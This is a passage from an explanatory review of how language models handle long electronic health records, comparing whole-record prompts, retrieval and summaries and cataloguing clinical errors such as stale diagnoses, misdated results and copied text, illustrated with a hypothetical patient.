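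More text sometimes made the results worse. When o4-mini gave the dates of each antibiotic course, the overlap with the specialist's dates was 0.66 out of 1 at 64,000 tokens, 0.61 at 128,000, and 0.59 with retrieval.

Retrieval also left out useful information for 32% of the antibiotics when the program sent only 20 chunks. For another group, 22.4% of the antibiotics that Myers and colleagues analysed, no selection method could have found the full answer because the notes did not contain it. The information was usually missing because the patient had come from another hospital.

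Concatenation did much worse in a study of atrial fibrillation, the heart condition that Mrs A has. *Leveraging electronic health records for atrial fibrillation cohort generation* (Domingo-Aldama, Merino Prado and colleagues, 2026) used Spanish discharge reports from the Basque health service. The models had to answer yes, no or unknown to whether the condition had returned or persisted between one month and two years after the first episode. The test included 108 patients.

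The baseline method joined all of a patient's reports into one prompt. With it, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025, was right for 34% of patients, below the 39% it would have scored by always answering "unknown". The same model reached 59% when it used a running summary, updated with each report. The researchers told the model to keep only relevant details in the summary, such as heart tracings and procedures to restore a normal rhythm.

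The most accurate language-model method had two steps. The model first searched the reports one at a time for the first episode. It then checked each later report for a recurrence, with the date of the first episode in the prompt. Gemma 3 12B reached 79% this way, close to the 82% of a system built on hand-written rules. When the prompt gave the number of days since the first episode instead of its date, the best score fell to 74%.

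Shorter prompts were only part of the improvement, because the stepwise prompts also contained a narrower question and the date the model needed. The method works when researchers want the same fact about thousands of patients and can plan the steps in advance, but a doctor's questions about one patient are less predictable. The study also tested only small models, none larger than 27 billion parameters. The best result from concatenation was 49%, by Llama 3.1 8B.

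### Yesterday's note and the effect of copying

Kruse and colleagues tested how much history a model needs to write the assessment and plan, the part of a daily intensive care note where the doctor lists the patient's problems and the treatment for each. The models always received that day's measurements. In some tests they also received the previous day's note, or all earlier notes from the stay.

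The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording in the doctor's note appears in the same order in the model's version.

| Model | No earlier note | Previous day's note | All earlier notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.6 | 33.2 | 32.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.2 | 20.7 | 21.6 |

The previous day's note doubled Llama 3's score, and the older notes added nothing. Small context windows may partly explain why the older notes didn't help. With all earlier notes included, the input averaged 6,875 tokens and reached nearly 10,000 by the fourth day, but Mistral could take only 4,000 tokens and Llama 3 only 8,000. Qwen, which could take 128,000, was the only one of the three to improve with the older notes, and it gained less than one point.

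Copy-forward probably explains part of the gain from including the previous day's note. If a doctor pasted yesterday's plan into today's note, a model that repeats it will match the wording whether or not the plan still fits the patient. The notes in this test came from MIMIC-III, an older database, and may contain less copying than the Portland notes that Grattan and colleagues studied.

But yesterday's note also contains information that the measurements lack, such as the doctors' working diagnosis, and the experiment did not separate the effect of that information from the effect of copying. A simple check would be to score yesterday's note, unchanged, as if a model had written it. If it scored about 33, Llama 3 would have added little. Researchers could also score only the sentences that were new that day. Until someone runs such checks, the result is weak evidence that one earlier note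 is enough, because a model could also score well by repeating an outdated plan.

In a separate test, the models wrote discharge summaries with and without retrieval. An emergency doctor compared ten pairs by Qwen and found slightly fewer fabrications with retrieval. Both versions included outdated or disproven diagnoses, so either method could put "lung cancer" in Mrs A's summary.

### Does retrieval still help stronger models?

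The best evidence comes from BRIE, the Stanford test on real notes, in which Cahoon and colleagues asked nine models 508 questions that a doctor might have when admitting a patient. They measured fact recall, the share of facts in the checked answer that also appeared in the model's answer. When given as many of the latest notes as would fit in the context window, Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 0.78 and GPT 5.4 had a recall of 0.72.

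Dense retrieval matched or beat that method with 69% fewer tokens on average. The gains were largest for cheap models, at 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but only 0.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 for GPT 5.4 Nano. Keyword search helped Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but made the other two worse. At Claude Opus 4.7 prices, limiting each prompt to the top 50 documents would cut the cost of running the whole test by 86%.

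Using the latest notes worked well partly because most answers were near the end of the record. For half of the questions, all the evidence was within about the last 38,000 tokens. Only 63 questions needed evidence from more than 180,000 tokens back. Cahoon and colleagues measured the distance to the most recent mention of each fact, so many old facts counted as closer to the end because doctors had copied them into later notes.

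Including the whole text works slightly better for shorter histories. *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tested eight methods on 385 synthetic conversations based on MIMIC-IV, with 6,271 questions. Using the whole history gave the best overall results for all four models, and dense retrieval, which sent the five most relevant visits, was one to four points behind. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the methods with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column covers questions whose answers were not in the history.

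| Text in the prompt | All questions | Laboratory value on a date | Trend over several visits | Treatment given | No answer in history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 70 | 84 | 47 | 95 | 75 |
| Retrieved visits | 66 | 79 | 43 | 93 | 79 |
| Table of events by visit | 60 | 92 | 41 | 69 | 44 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 52 | 49 | 39 | 66 | 73 |
| 500-token summary | 46 | 36 | 34 | 45 | 74 |
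| Latest visit | 45 | 12 | 35 | 37 | 93 |

The table of events was the best source for single laboratory values, and the short summary omitted most of these values. Doubling the summary to 1,000 tokens did not fix its problem with trends. The latest visit scored high in the last column, but a model that always declined to answer would score 100 there.

Summaries and extracted facts also lost the links between events. In a small test, Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each of 19 histories saying that a doctor had connected a finding with a diagnosis. Two systems that store extracted facts preserved at most one of the 19 links, and the summaries preserved none, although they usually kept the finding. A summary of Mrs A's record could likewise state that she bled and stopped warfarin in 2021 without connecting the two.

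These histories were short. The published caching figures imply that the eight methods averaged about 2,600 input tokens per answer, so the full histories can't have averaged much more than 20,000 tokens. The small advantage of including the whole history may not hold for a record of 240,000 tokens.

Stronger models also recognise false premises more often. Given the whole history, GPT-5.1 recognised 90.2% of them in *MedLoCoMo*, while the four small models that Akinrele and colleagues tested recognised between 12% and 17%. The scoring and the sample of questions differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. GPT-5.1 had more trouble combining evidence across admissions. It correctly answered 88.4% of questions about one admission but only 39.9% of those about several. Akinrele and colleagues cite LongMedBench, a 2026 test of fact retrieval, reasoning about time and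 clinical decisions, as further evidence that a model with access to a history may still reason poorly over it.

More elaborate methods have mixed results. On BRIE, agents did no better than dense retrieval, and with Claude Opus 4.7 they scored 0.08 lower than prompts containing the latest notes.

In *CliCARE*, Li, Liang and colleagues turned cancer records into graphs of dated events and matched them with treatment guidelines. On records from a Chinese hospital, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries scored 4.98 out of 5 with this system and 2.74 with standard retrieval. However, Gemini was one of the three models that scored the summaries, and even the longest third of the records averaged under 10,000 tokens.

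For strong models, then, retrieval mainly saves money, and its accuracy is close to that of a long prompt. It still makes cheap models more accurate, and it is necessary when the record doesn't fit in the context window.

### Matching the method to the question

The best choice for Mrs A depends on how many parts of her record the answer needs and whether a search can find them.

| Question | What to send | Why |
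|---|---|---|
| Which drugs does she take now? | All prescription entries and the latest notes | A recent note may record a change that is missing from the prescriptions |
| Are her kidneys getting worse? | Every creatinine result, with dates | A search may return only some of the values |
| Why did her doctors stop the warfarin? | Retrieved passages, or all notes from June 2021 | The evidence is in one place |
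| Does she have lung cancer? | Retrieved passages and every pathology report | The copied notes may rank above the biopsy |
| Has she ever had a heart attack? | The whole record | A search that finds nothing may have missed it |
| What is her medical history? | The whole record | The answer draws on every year |

With a window of 1 million tokens, the last two questions need only one prompt. A window of 128,000 is too small, even if removing template text and repeated passages shortened her notes by 47%, as it did in the random Stanford sample. About 127,000 tokens would remain, leaving almost no space for the instructions and the answer. The program would have to divide the record by period and keep the dates and sources in each partial summary.

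The prompt about her breathlessness today should combine several parts of the record. Her structured entries might take 10,000 tokens, her 20 latest notes 12,000, and 60 retrieved chunks about her heart and lungs another 8,000, for a total of 30,000 tokens, or an eighth of the record. The search could find an old test that the latest notes do not mention. In BRIE, it found the most recent lung function test of a patient with a cough and breathlessness. If the shorter prompt does not contain the answer, the program should try the whole record before it reports to the doctor that the answer is not there.

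## Errors that arise when records are joined in one prompt

The model receives one long text made from documents that many people wrote over seven years, whether a program sends Mrs A's whole record or an eighth of it. In the hospital's software, a doctor opens each note separately and sees its date, author and the visit it belongs to, and the medication list shows only current drugs. Much of that information is lost when a program joins the documents end to end.

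Joining records makes the boundaries between encounters hard to see. A line such as "Admitted 3 June 2021" may be followed by 20,000 tokens of notes, most with no date nearby. "Short of breath today" then reads the same whether a nurse typed it in 2021 or this morning.

Joining records also makes each author's authority less clear. The pathologist's finding from Mrs A's biopsy and the old line that the resident pasted into a note both appear as a few words of plain text, although a doctor would give them very different weight.

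A later entry can cancel an earlier one, and joined text doesn't mark this. For example, when a patient stops warfarin, the prescription table gives the drug an end date, but the notes still contain "start warfarin", with "stop warfarin" about a hundred pages later. The model has to find both lines and work out that the patient no longer takes the drug. Date labels, source labels and merged drug entries restore some of this information, but only if the program that prepared the text had it.

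### Four errors in one sentence

Suppose a model writes this summary for the emergency doctor who meets Mrs A today:

> 74-year-old woman with lung cancer, on warfarin, presents with breathlessness and new atrial fibrillation. Creatinine today 1.6 mg/dL.

| Words in the summary | What the record shows | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| "new atrial fibrillation" | Diagnosed in March 2019 | Doctors look for a recent cause of a rhythm she has had for seven years |
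| "Creatinine today 1.6" | 1.6 is from June 2025; today's value is 1.9 | Staff choose a drug dose for kidneys that work better than hers |
| "on warfarin" | Stopped in June 2021; apixaban since 2022 | Someone prescribes warfarin on top of apixaban, and she bleeds |
| "lung cancer" | Biopsy benign in May 2023 | Doctors blame a tumour for her breathlessness and are slower to check her heart |

All four phrases could have been copied from her notes, including "new atrial fibrillation", which was correct in 2019. A program that only searched the record for matching words would not flag any errors in the summary.

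### Old conditions as new, old results as today's

In timeline collapse, a model presents an old or chronic condition as new. In result misattribution, it assigns a test result from an earlier encounter to the current one. Both errors probably arise because doctors write in the present tense. A note from the day of a diagnosis describes the condition as new, and a model that does not account for the note's date may repeat that description.

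Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, found both errors when they tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They used it to write a "one-liner", the sentence at the start of an emergency doctor's note that gives the patient's background and the reason for the visit. The patients were adults who visited the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between March 2022 and March 2024 and had stayed in the hospital before.

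GPT-4o received the complaint the triage nurse had recorded and chose which notes to read. It could choose from up to seven notes, each of a different type, such as a discharge summary or a scan report. With only instructions in the prompt, it confused past and present, describing chronic conditions as acute complaints and assigning old test results to the current visit.

Golchini and colleagues then added three examples to each prompt. A program found the most similar cases with the same kind of complaint and inserted the one-liners physicians had written for them. They report that this substantially reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. They give no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

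Next, 21 emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's summaries, written with the examples, to the treating physicians' summaries. They reviewed 99 visits without knowing who wrote which summary, and rated each summary from 1 to 5.

| Rating | GPT-4o with examples | Treating physician |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.88 | 3.21 |

The reviewers preferred GPT-4o's summary in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and rated the other 11 as equal. However, the comparison was biased towards the model because the reviewers saw only the notes, while the treating physicians had also spoken to the patient. A fact that a physician learned from the patient could therefore look made up. Golchini and colleagues regard the differences as an upper limit for this reason. Only one reviewer rated each case. The ratings also don't measure the effect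 of the examples, because nobody rated the summaries that GPT-4o wrote without them.

The input was short, averaging about 5,600 words of notes per patient, all from the most recent earlier admission. GPT-4o requested only about half of these notes. Mrs A's notes are about 25 times as long as the average patient's full set. If GPT-4o could confuse one earlier admission with the present visit, a record of many admissions gives a model more chances to make the same mistake, though a stronger model may make it less often.

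The simplest fix is to put today's complaint, measurements and results under a separate, dated heading, and to require a date for every result in the summary. Software can then check that any value described as today's matches an entry from today. Golchini and colleagues also recommend links to the source notes, a doctor's review of every statement about timing, and a log of timeline errors. Any examples in the prompt are safer with invented patients than real ones, because a detail from an example could end up in the summary.

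### Disproved diagnoses and stopped drugs

A suspicion often leaves more text in a record than the test that disproves it. A possible tumour leads to a referral, a scan, a clinic visit and several notes expressing concern, while the benign biopsy result may take up one short report. A model that reads all of these has to give the biopsy report more weight than everything before it.

Physicians can also list a suspected diagnosis that later tests did not support. A reviewer in Golchini and colleagues' study noticed that GPT-4o's and the physician's summaries of one patient both listed a clot in a large vein of the brain. Doctors had suspected the clot at first, but the final MRI scan did not show one.

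*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) measured how often an unconfirmed diagnosis passes from a note into a summary, using 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. For each test, one model rewrote a passage in two versions, identical except that one also mentioned, as an unresolved possibility, a disease that appeared nowhere else in the record. A second model then wrote the hospital course, the part of the discharge summary that recounts the stay, from each version.

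With Gemma 4 26B as the second model, the planted disease appeared in 24.6% of summaries when that disease often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other open models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The rate also depended on how much text the planted diagnosis took up. When a different model wrote shorter insertions, Gemma's rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%, respectively.

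The summaries nearly always kept "possible" or a similar word, and at most 0.6% presented the disease as confirmed. But even a "possible" cancer can lead to scans and biopsies. A clinician on the team judged that 14 of 24 planted diagnoses were indeed suspicions without support. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and five of the seven were likely to cause unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The usual quality scores hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

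Mrs A's case differs in two ways. Her record contains a biopsy that disproves the diagnosis, which should help the model. But the copied notes have dropped the word "possible", so a model that repeats them accurately will present the cancer as a fact.

An earlier judgement in the prompt can also influence a model's new judgement when the evidence hasn't changed. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how likely an intensive care patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. They changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. Some influence would be reasonable if the earlier estimate rested on information missing from the new data, but here the researchers chose the earlier estimates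 themselves.

The model also responded more to evidence of worsening than to evidence of improvement. Strong evidence that breathing had worsened raised its estimate by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of this gap arises because a low estimate has little room to fall. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for that, the gap remained for moderate and strong evidence but not for subtle changes. If other models behave in the same way, a benign biopsy may lower their estimate of cancer risk less than the original scan raised it.

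The prompt should show each prescription's status from the structured record, so that stopped drugs are marked as stopped. Diagnoses need a similar status line, such as "Lung cancer: suspected on scan, 2023; ruled out by biopsy, 2023-05-09". *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for storing records as linked events, points out that a retracted diagnosis still closely matches a search for it, so a retrieval program should send the report that cancelled a diagnosis along with any note that mentions the diagnosis. Someone has to link the two, and a wrong link could hide a real disease, so the program should also keep the original lines.

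### Copied text counted as confirmation

Three of Mrs A's notes contain the words "lung cancer", and one pathology report contradicts them. A model may count the notes as three independent pieces of evidence against the report, whereas a doctor who knew they were copies would count them as one claim.

The clearest evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, each in a small table with a named source. The models generally favoured a government agency over a social media user, but all 13 favoured the user when the user's table appeared twice.

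| Social media claim in the prompt | Average shift towards the claim |
|---|---|
| Two tables from different users | 34 points |
| The same user's table twice | 30 points |
| One table naming two users | 6 points |

The shift is the change, in percentage points, in the probability that the models gave to the answer. Repeating the text had almost the same effect as adding a second source, while naming a second source without repeating the text had little effect. An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference. Extra training of a small model, combined with an instruction about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79%.

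Paraphrases can have a similar effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared documents that made distinct arguments with documents that reworded a single argument. With one or two documents, distinct arguments were more likely to change a model's answer. As the number grew towards ten, the reworded copies became more persuasive. Software that removes only exact duplicates would leave reworded copies in a patient's record.

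Repetition had much less effect in other experiments. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models gave exact repetitions far less weight than new messages. Zeng and Zhang found that redundant evidence left 97% of Qwen3-8B's risk estimates unchanged. When Liu and colleagues added copied notes until the copies made up half of each record, the summaries stayed about as good.

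These results may be compatible. In the tests by Zeng and Zhang and by Liu and colleagues, the repeated text agreed with the rest of the record, so counting it twice did no harm. Schuster and colleagues repeated a claim that conflicted with a better source, as in Mrs A's record. Their models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so a stronger model that can reason may do better. The experiment is still a good reason to collapse copies into one before the model reads the record.

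The 6-point result supports keeping the earliest copy of a repeated sentence and a count of the later copies. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) extends this idea by sorting retrieved records into groups for each claim before the model writes its answer. Almost every patient would need a step like this, since 484 of the 500 hospital admissions in *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, contained at least one repeated sentence.

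AI-written summaries in a patient's record can make new summaries less accurate. When Liu and colleagues filled half the record with such summaries, another model rated the accuracy of the new ones 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when they used the same amount of copied human text. The effect was modest but appeared in all seven models they tested. Rewording human notes with AI did no measurable harm, so the problem came from what the AI summaries contained. A program that prepares a record should preferably leave out AI-written summaries, or at least label them, because the record still contains the original notes.

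### Facts missed because of their position

Language models use text in the middle of a long prompt less well than text at the ends, a problem researchers call "lost in the middle" after a 2024 paper of that name. In the paper's tests, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for information in the middle than for information at the ends. If Mrs A's notes are spread evenly over the years, her benign biopsy is just past the middle of the record, and all the copies of "lung cancer" come after it.

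In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) tested whether models' accuracy depends on where the answer is in a patient record. The study used six models' answers to MedAlign, a set of questions that clinicians wrote about real Stanford records. Basu divided each record into ten equal parts by time and compared accuracy according to which part contained the answer.

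Accuracy was highest (59.5%) 20–30% of the way through the record and lowest (37.6%) 70–80% of the way through. This gap of 21.9 points does not fit the idea that models neglect the middle. Accuracy averaged 43.2% over the middle 40% of the record and 45.2% elsewhere. The models were also old, and included versions of GPT-4 with a window of 32,000 tokens. The records averaged 78,000 tokens, so some of the missing facts were probably never in the prompt. The study is therefore weak evidence that position itself caused the errors.

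Most test questions would not reveal the effect, because few concern the middle years of a patient's record. In *TIMER*, Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025) found that 55% of the questions in MedAlign concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write questions about long records, its questions concentrated on the beginning and the end.

This error can be hard to notice because a model that misses the right entry often uses another one. Basu sorted 81 wrong answers from a small model that was given text chosen by keyword search. In 64% of them, the model reasoned correctly but from the wrong entry, which produced a medically plausible mistake. It refused to answer in only 1%.

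Dividing the record into periods shortens each input and puts the middle years in a separate prompt. Basu tested a version of this with Qwen2.5-7B, which summarised about 30 events at a time and then answered from the summaries. Accuracy was 3.6% when the model received the record truncated to 16,000 tokens, and 14.5% when it used the summaries. A small program trained to choose relevant sentences reached 25.3%. These scores are too low to recommend either method for clinical use, and the test had only 83 questions. A hospital would learn more by moving the same note to the beginning, middle and end of a long prompt and checking whether its own model's answer changes.

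### Wrong trends and wrong order

To determine whether Mrs A's kidneys have worsened over the past year, a model has to identify today's date, find the right results, put them in order and compare them. An error at any step can produce a fluent but false sentence. For example, if the model compared only the results from 2022 and 2023, it would output that her creatinine was stable at 1.0.

Cui and colleagues identified three types of failure on records from Stanford. Their examples come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024:

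- **Wrong period.** A question asked how a patient's weight had changed over the past year. The model reported a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg between June and December 2021. By January 2023 the weight had fallen to 64 kg.
- **Wrong trend.** The model reported that a patient's hearing loss had improved over time, although nothing in the record showed any improvement.
- **Wrong order.** Asked for a child's height at age 9, the model gave 135.3 cm, a measurement from age 8. The correct height was 139 cm.

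To reduce these errors, Cui and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 5,000 question-and-answer pairs about patient records, each with the dates of the evidence. They trained two small models on these pairs and tested them on MedAlign and on TIMER-Bench, their own set of questions that need evidence from several dates. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini marked correct.

| Model | TIMER-Bench, before | TIMER-Bench, after | MedAlign, before | MedAlign, after |
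|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.4 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 60.4 |

Training on dated questions about long records raised Llama's scores by about seven points on both TIMER-Bench and MedAlign. Training it on ordinary short medical questions instead gave 59.5% on TIMER-Bench and 45.9% on MedAlign, so most of the gain came from the dated questions. Qwen gained about two points, which is within the margin of error. It scored higher before training than Llama did afterwards, so choosing a better model helped more than the training did. Gemini wrote both the training questions and TIMER-Bench, so some of the gain on that test may come from learning Gemini's style. Clinicians wrote the MedAlign questions, which makes the gain there better evidence that the training works.

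Newer models still have trouble with trends. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on trends than on single laboratory values.

Trained classifiers can label one event as before, after or overlapping another. In *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers* (Polisetty and Godavarthi, 2026), small models that read up to 4,096 tokens scored above 93 out of 100. But fixed rules had produced the labels for both training and testing. Physicians who checked 200 of these labels agreed with only 160, so a high score partly means that the model has learned the rules' mistakes.

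Ordinary software is a better choice than a language model for handling numbers. It can select every creatinine result in the requested period, sort the results by date and print the change beside them. The model then only has to explain the figures. For events that appear only in notes, the prompt can ask for a dated list first and then a description, so that a doctor can see which dates the description relies on.

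### False statements accepted as true

Some errors come from statements that were once true or that a doctor had reason to suspect. Others come from statements that were never true, text from another patient's file, or instructions that someone planted for the model. A model may accept these because they look like the rest of the record.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested language models with false medical advice. They used real discharge summaries from MIMIC with one made-up recommendation inserted into each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a discharge note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Several models treated this as normal guidance.

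The study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, although Mount Sinai's own announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The acceptance rates below come from Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

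| Test | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All models and sources | About 32% |
| Discharge notes, neutral wording | 46.1% |
| Reddit posts, neutral wording | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, overall | 10.6% |
| Most susceptible model | 63.6% |

The researchers concluded that models are more likely to accept claims written in clinical language. The effects of prompt wording give this some support, because the models accepted more false claims when a senior clinician appeared to endorse them. When a claim was presented as having many supporters, acceptance fell by almost 20 points. But the difference between discharge notes and Reddit posts may have another cause. Popular myths have been debunked many times online, so the training data probably included the corrections, while the advice in the discharge notes was new.

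The test also differs from summarising a record. The models could reject the advice about cold milk because they know some medicine, but a model can't use general knowledge to determine whether Mrs A has lung cancer, since many women of her age do. A model can therefore accept a plausible false fact about a patient more easily than bad advice, and the 46.1% figure is weak evidence of how often that happens.

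The two problems need different fixes. A second prompt, or a program with a drug reference, can check the advice in a note against accepted treatment. Correcting a false fact about a patient requires better evidence from the same record, such as the pathology report or the medication log. If the record contains no such evidence, the summary should cite the note and its date so the doctor can ask the patient.

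### The cost of leaving history out

Dropping older history from a prompt leaves fewer old statements for the model to confuse with new ones, but it also causes errors. Tests by Akinrele and colleagues showed this for questions about older admissions. *MedBeads* warns that a model with a partial record may still give a coherent answer, so the reader won't notice what is missing. If a program dropped everything in Mrs A's record from before 2025, the model would be less likely to list warfarin as a current drug, but it couldn't warn her doctors that she once bled from the gut while taking a drug to prevent clots.

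Stronger models also lose less accuracy on long records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared accuracy on the shortest and longest quarters of a set of records, which ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 61.3% to 40.6% for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The largest drop, from 92.6% to 6.2%, occurred in a model whose input limit was shorter than the longest records. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models in the Mount Sinai study tended to accept fewer false claims, though there were exceptions.

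Larger models were not consistently better at handling old judgements. Zeng and Zhang tested eight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Showing each model its own earlier estimate increased its average error by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The larger Qwen and Mistral models were less prone to harmful changes than the smaller ones, but the larger MedGemma model was slightly more prone. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may well do better.

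*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) tested whether three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, could find conflicts between treatment guidelines. Each found fewer than one in five. A clash in patient notes between "lung cancer" and "biopsy benign" should be easier to spot, but asking the model to point out contradictions is still a weak safeguard unless the prompt also puts the conflicting entries side by side.

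## Writing a summary of a patient's history

The emergency doctor who meets Mrs A has a few minutes to find out what could be making her breathless and which drugs she takes. The team that sends her home will need to tell her general practitioner (GP) what changed during the stay, and a kidney specialist will want every creatinine result. One summary won't suit all of them, so a hospital has to decide who a summary is for before anyone writes a prompt.

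### What different readers need

Emergency doctors want very short summaries with correct dates. Reviewers in the study by Golchini and colleagues who explained their choices between two one-sentence summaries praised history relevant to the present complaint, such as an old heart rhythm problem in a patient who had fallen. One preferred a summary because it "actually gets the date right". The physicians who advised on *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) asked for a two-part summary, so the system writes a list of three critical findings that matter whatever the complaint, then a paragraph about the complaint. Small models on two inexpensive computers produced both parts in under 30 seconds without sending the record outside the hospital.

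A discharge summary typically contains an account of the hospital stay, along with diagnoses, medications, allergies and test results. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* notes that one clinician often has to gather this information from many colleagues' notes. A hospital doctor interviewed by Stanford University (2026) estimated that each summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes.

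GPs and specialists want different things from a discharge summary. *Tailoring Discharge Summaries to Health Care Providers' Needs* (Deschepper, Rogge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 33 health care workers in and around Ghent, Belgium, nearly all of them doctors. GPs asked for medication changes more often than specialists did, by 15 percentage points. Specialists more often asked for procedures during the stay (by 25 points) and laboratory results (by 13). The researchers had written an instruction for each possible answer, so a script could combine a doctor's choices into a personal prompt. They have not yet tested whether doctors prefer the resulting summaries.

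Specialists may need details that a general summary would leave out. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o with retrieval to summarise scanned records from other hospitals. In a first test, the model often wrote "core biopsy" without the type of scan that guided the needle, which surgeons need to know, so the team added that detail to the prompt. In a pilot with 62 patients, users still rated 28 summaries low for thoroughness. They reported errors in 25, and 13 of those errors could have affected treatment. One summary named the wrong breast, and another reported atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) as cancer.

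Models also tend to include too much. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians agreed in 92% of ratings that summaries by other clinicians contained nothing superfluous, compared with 41% for AI summaries. The AI summaries omitted less, however. A word limit in the prompt can reduce superfluous detail but cause more omissions, which is another reason to decide first what the reader needs.

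Readers need to know what data a summary is based on. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) tested their company's summaries of patient app data with clinicians at a London hospital. Some of the lowest ratings, 2.5 to 3 out of 5, went to summaries that appeared to use outdated data because they did not state the period they covered. Some apparent dosing errors arose because reviewers expected medication data that the model had never received. Stating the dates and sources of the data in each summary would have prevented both misunderstandings.

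### From a list of facts to a draft

Once the hospital has chosen the reader, the work has five steps:

1. Name the facts that the summary must contain, as questions the record can answer. "Which anticoagulant does she take, at what dose, and since when?" is better than "medication history".
2. Extract an answer to each question, with its date, its source and the original words. If the record has no answer, leave a blank.
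3. Settle conflicts between the answers, or mark them for the doctor.
4. Draft the summary from the extracted answers, within the word limit.
5. Link each sentence to the entries that support it.

Keeping the original words helps with the third step, because a doctor's phrasing can mislead. Liu and colleagues give the example of a note that calls the return of a cancer "unlikely". The doctor may have written this only because the patient kept asking, but a model may interpret it as meaning that the team is still considering a recurrence.

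A single prompt can cover all five steps. Other designs split the steps among several prompts, which lets the programmer inspect the intermediate output.

### One prompt for the whole summary

In the company abstract *Patient Records to Timelines*, Selvaraj, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) describe joining each cancer patient's documents, a median of 139, into one prompt. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a timeline of diagnoses, treatments and side effects, with supporting excerpts. The timelines averaged about 9,000 characters, 96% shorter than the original records.

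Staff had already extracted 3,839 facts by hand from the records of the 763 patients. GPT-4o checked the timelines against these facts and judged that 76.3% of the facts appeared correctly, 17.3% were missing and 5.3% were wrong. Selvaraj and colleagues attribute many of the missing facts to rules that the staff had followed but the prompt did not contain, such as which of several dates counts as the date of diagnosis. They don't say how many, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a more exact prompt would recover some of the missing facts.

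*Demo* (2025) provides some support for this. It tested summaries for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment, and compared a general prompt with one that named the facts the board needs, such as each line of treatment and the patient's response. The specialised prompt improved the completeness of the summaries more than any other change tested. A list of the facts needed is therefore worth writing even for the simplest design.

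A single prompt is cheap to run and easy to maintain, but it leaves no intermediate list to show where a fact was lost. The notes must also fit in the model's context window, which a hospital may be unable to change. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a tool that Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, supplied to a Dutch hospital in 2025. The tool used GPT-4o with a window of 128,000 tokens, and the researchers could not substitute another model. A window of that size is enough for most single stays but too small for Mrs A's notes.

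### A list of questions for each disease

Verma and colleagues built the extract-then-write design for patients entering hospital with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Doctors on the team wrote a list of 20 items, which they call a summary bundle:

| Group | What the model looks for |
|---|---|
| Type and cause | Whether the heart fails to contract or to fill; severity of symptoms; whether blocked arteries are the cause |
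| Related illness | Rhythm problems; valve disease |
| Procedures | Implanted defibrillator or pacemaker; stents, bypass surgery and similar |
| Measurements | Weight without excess fluid ("dry weight"); usual creatinine and BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart |
| Imaging | Findings of the latest heart ultrasound |
| Drugs | Standard heart failure drugs; diuretics; other heart drugs; reasons for avoiding a drug |
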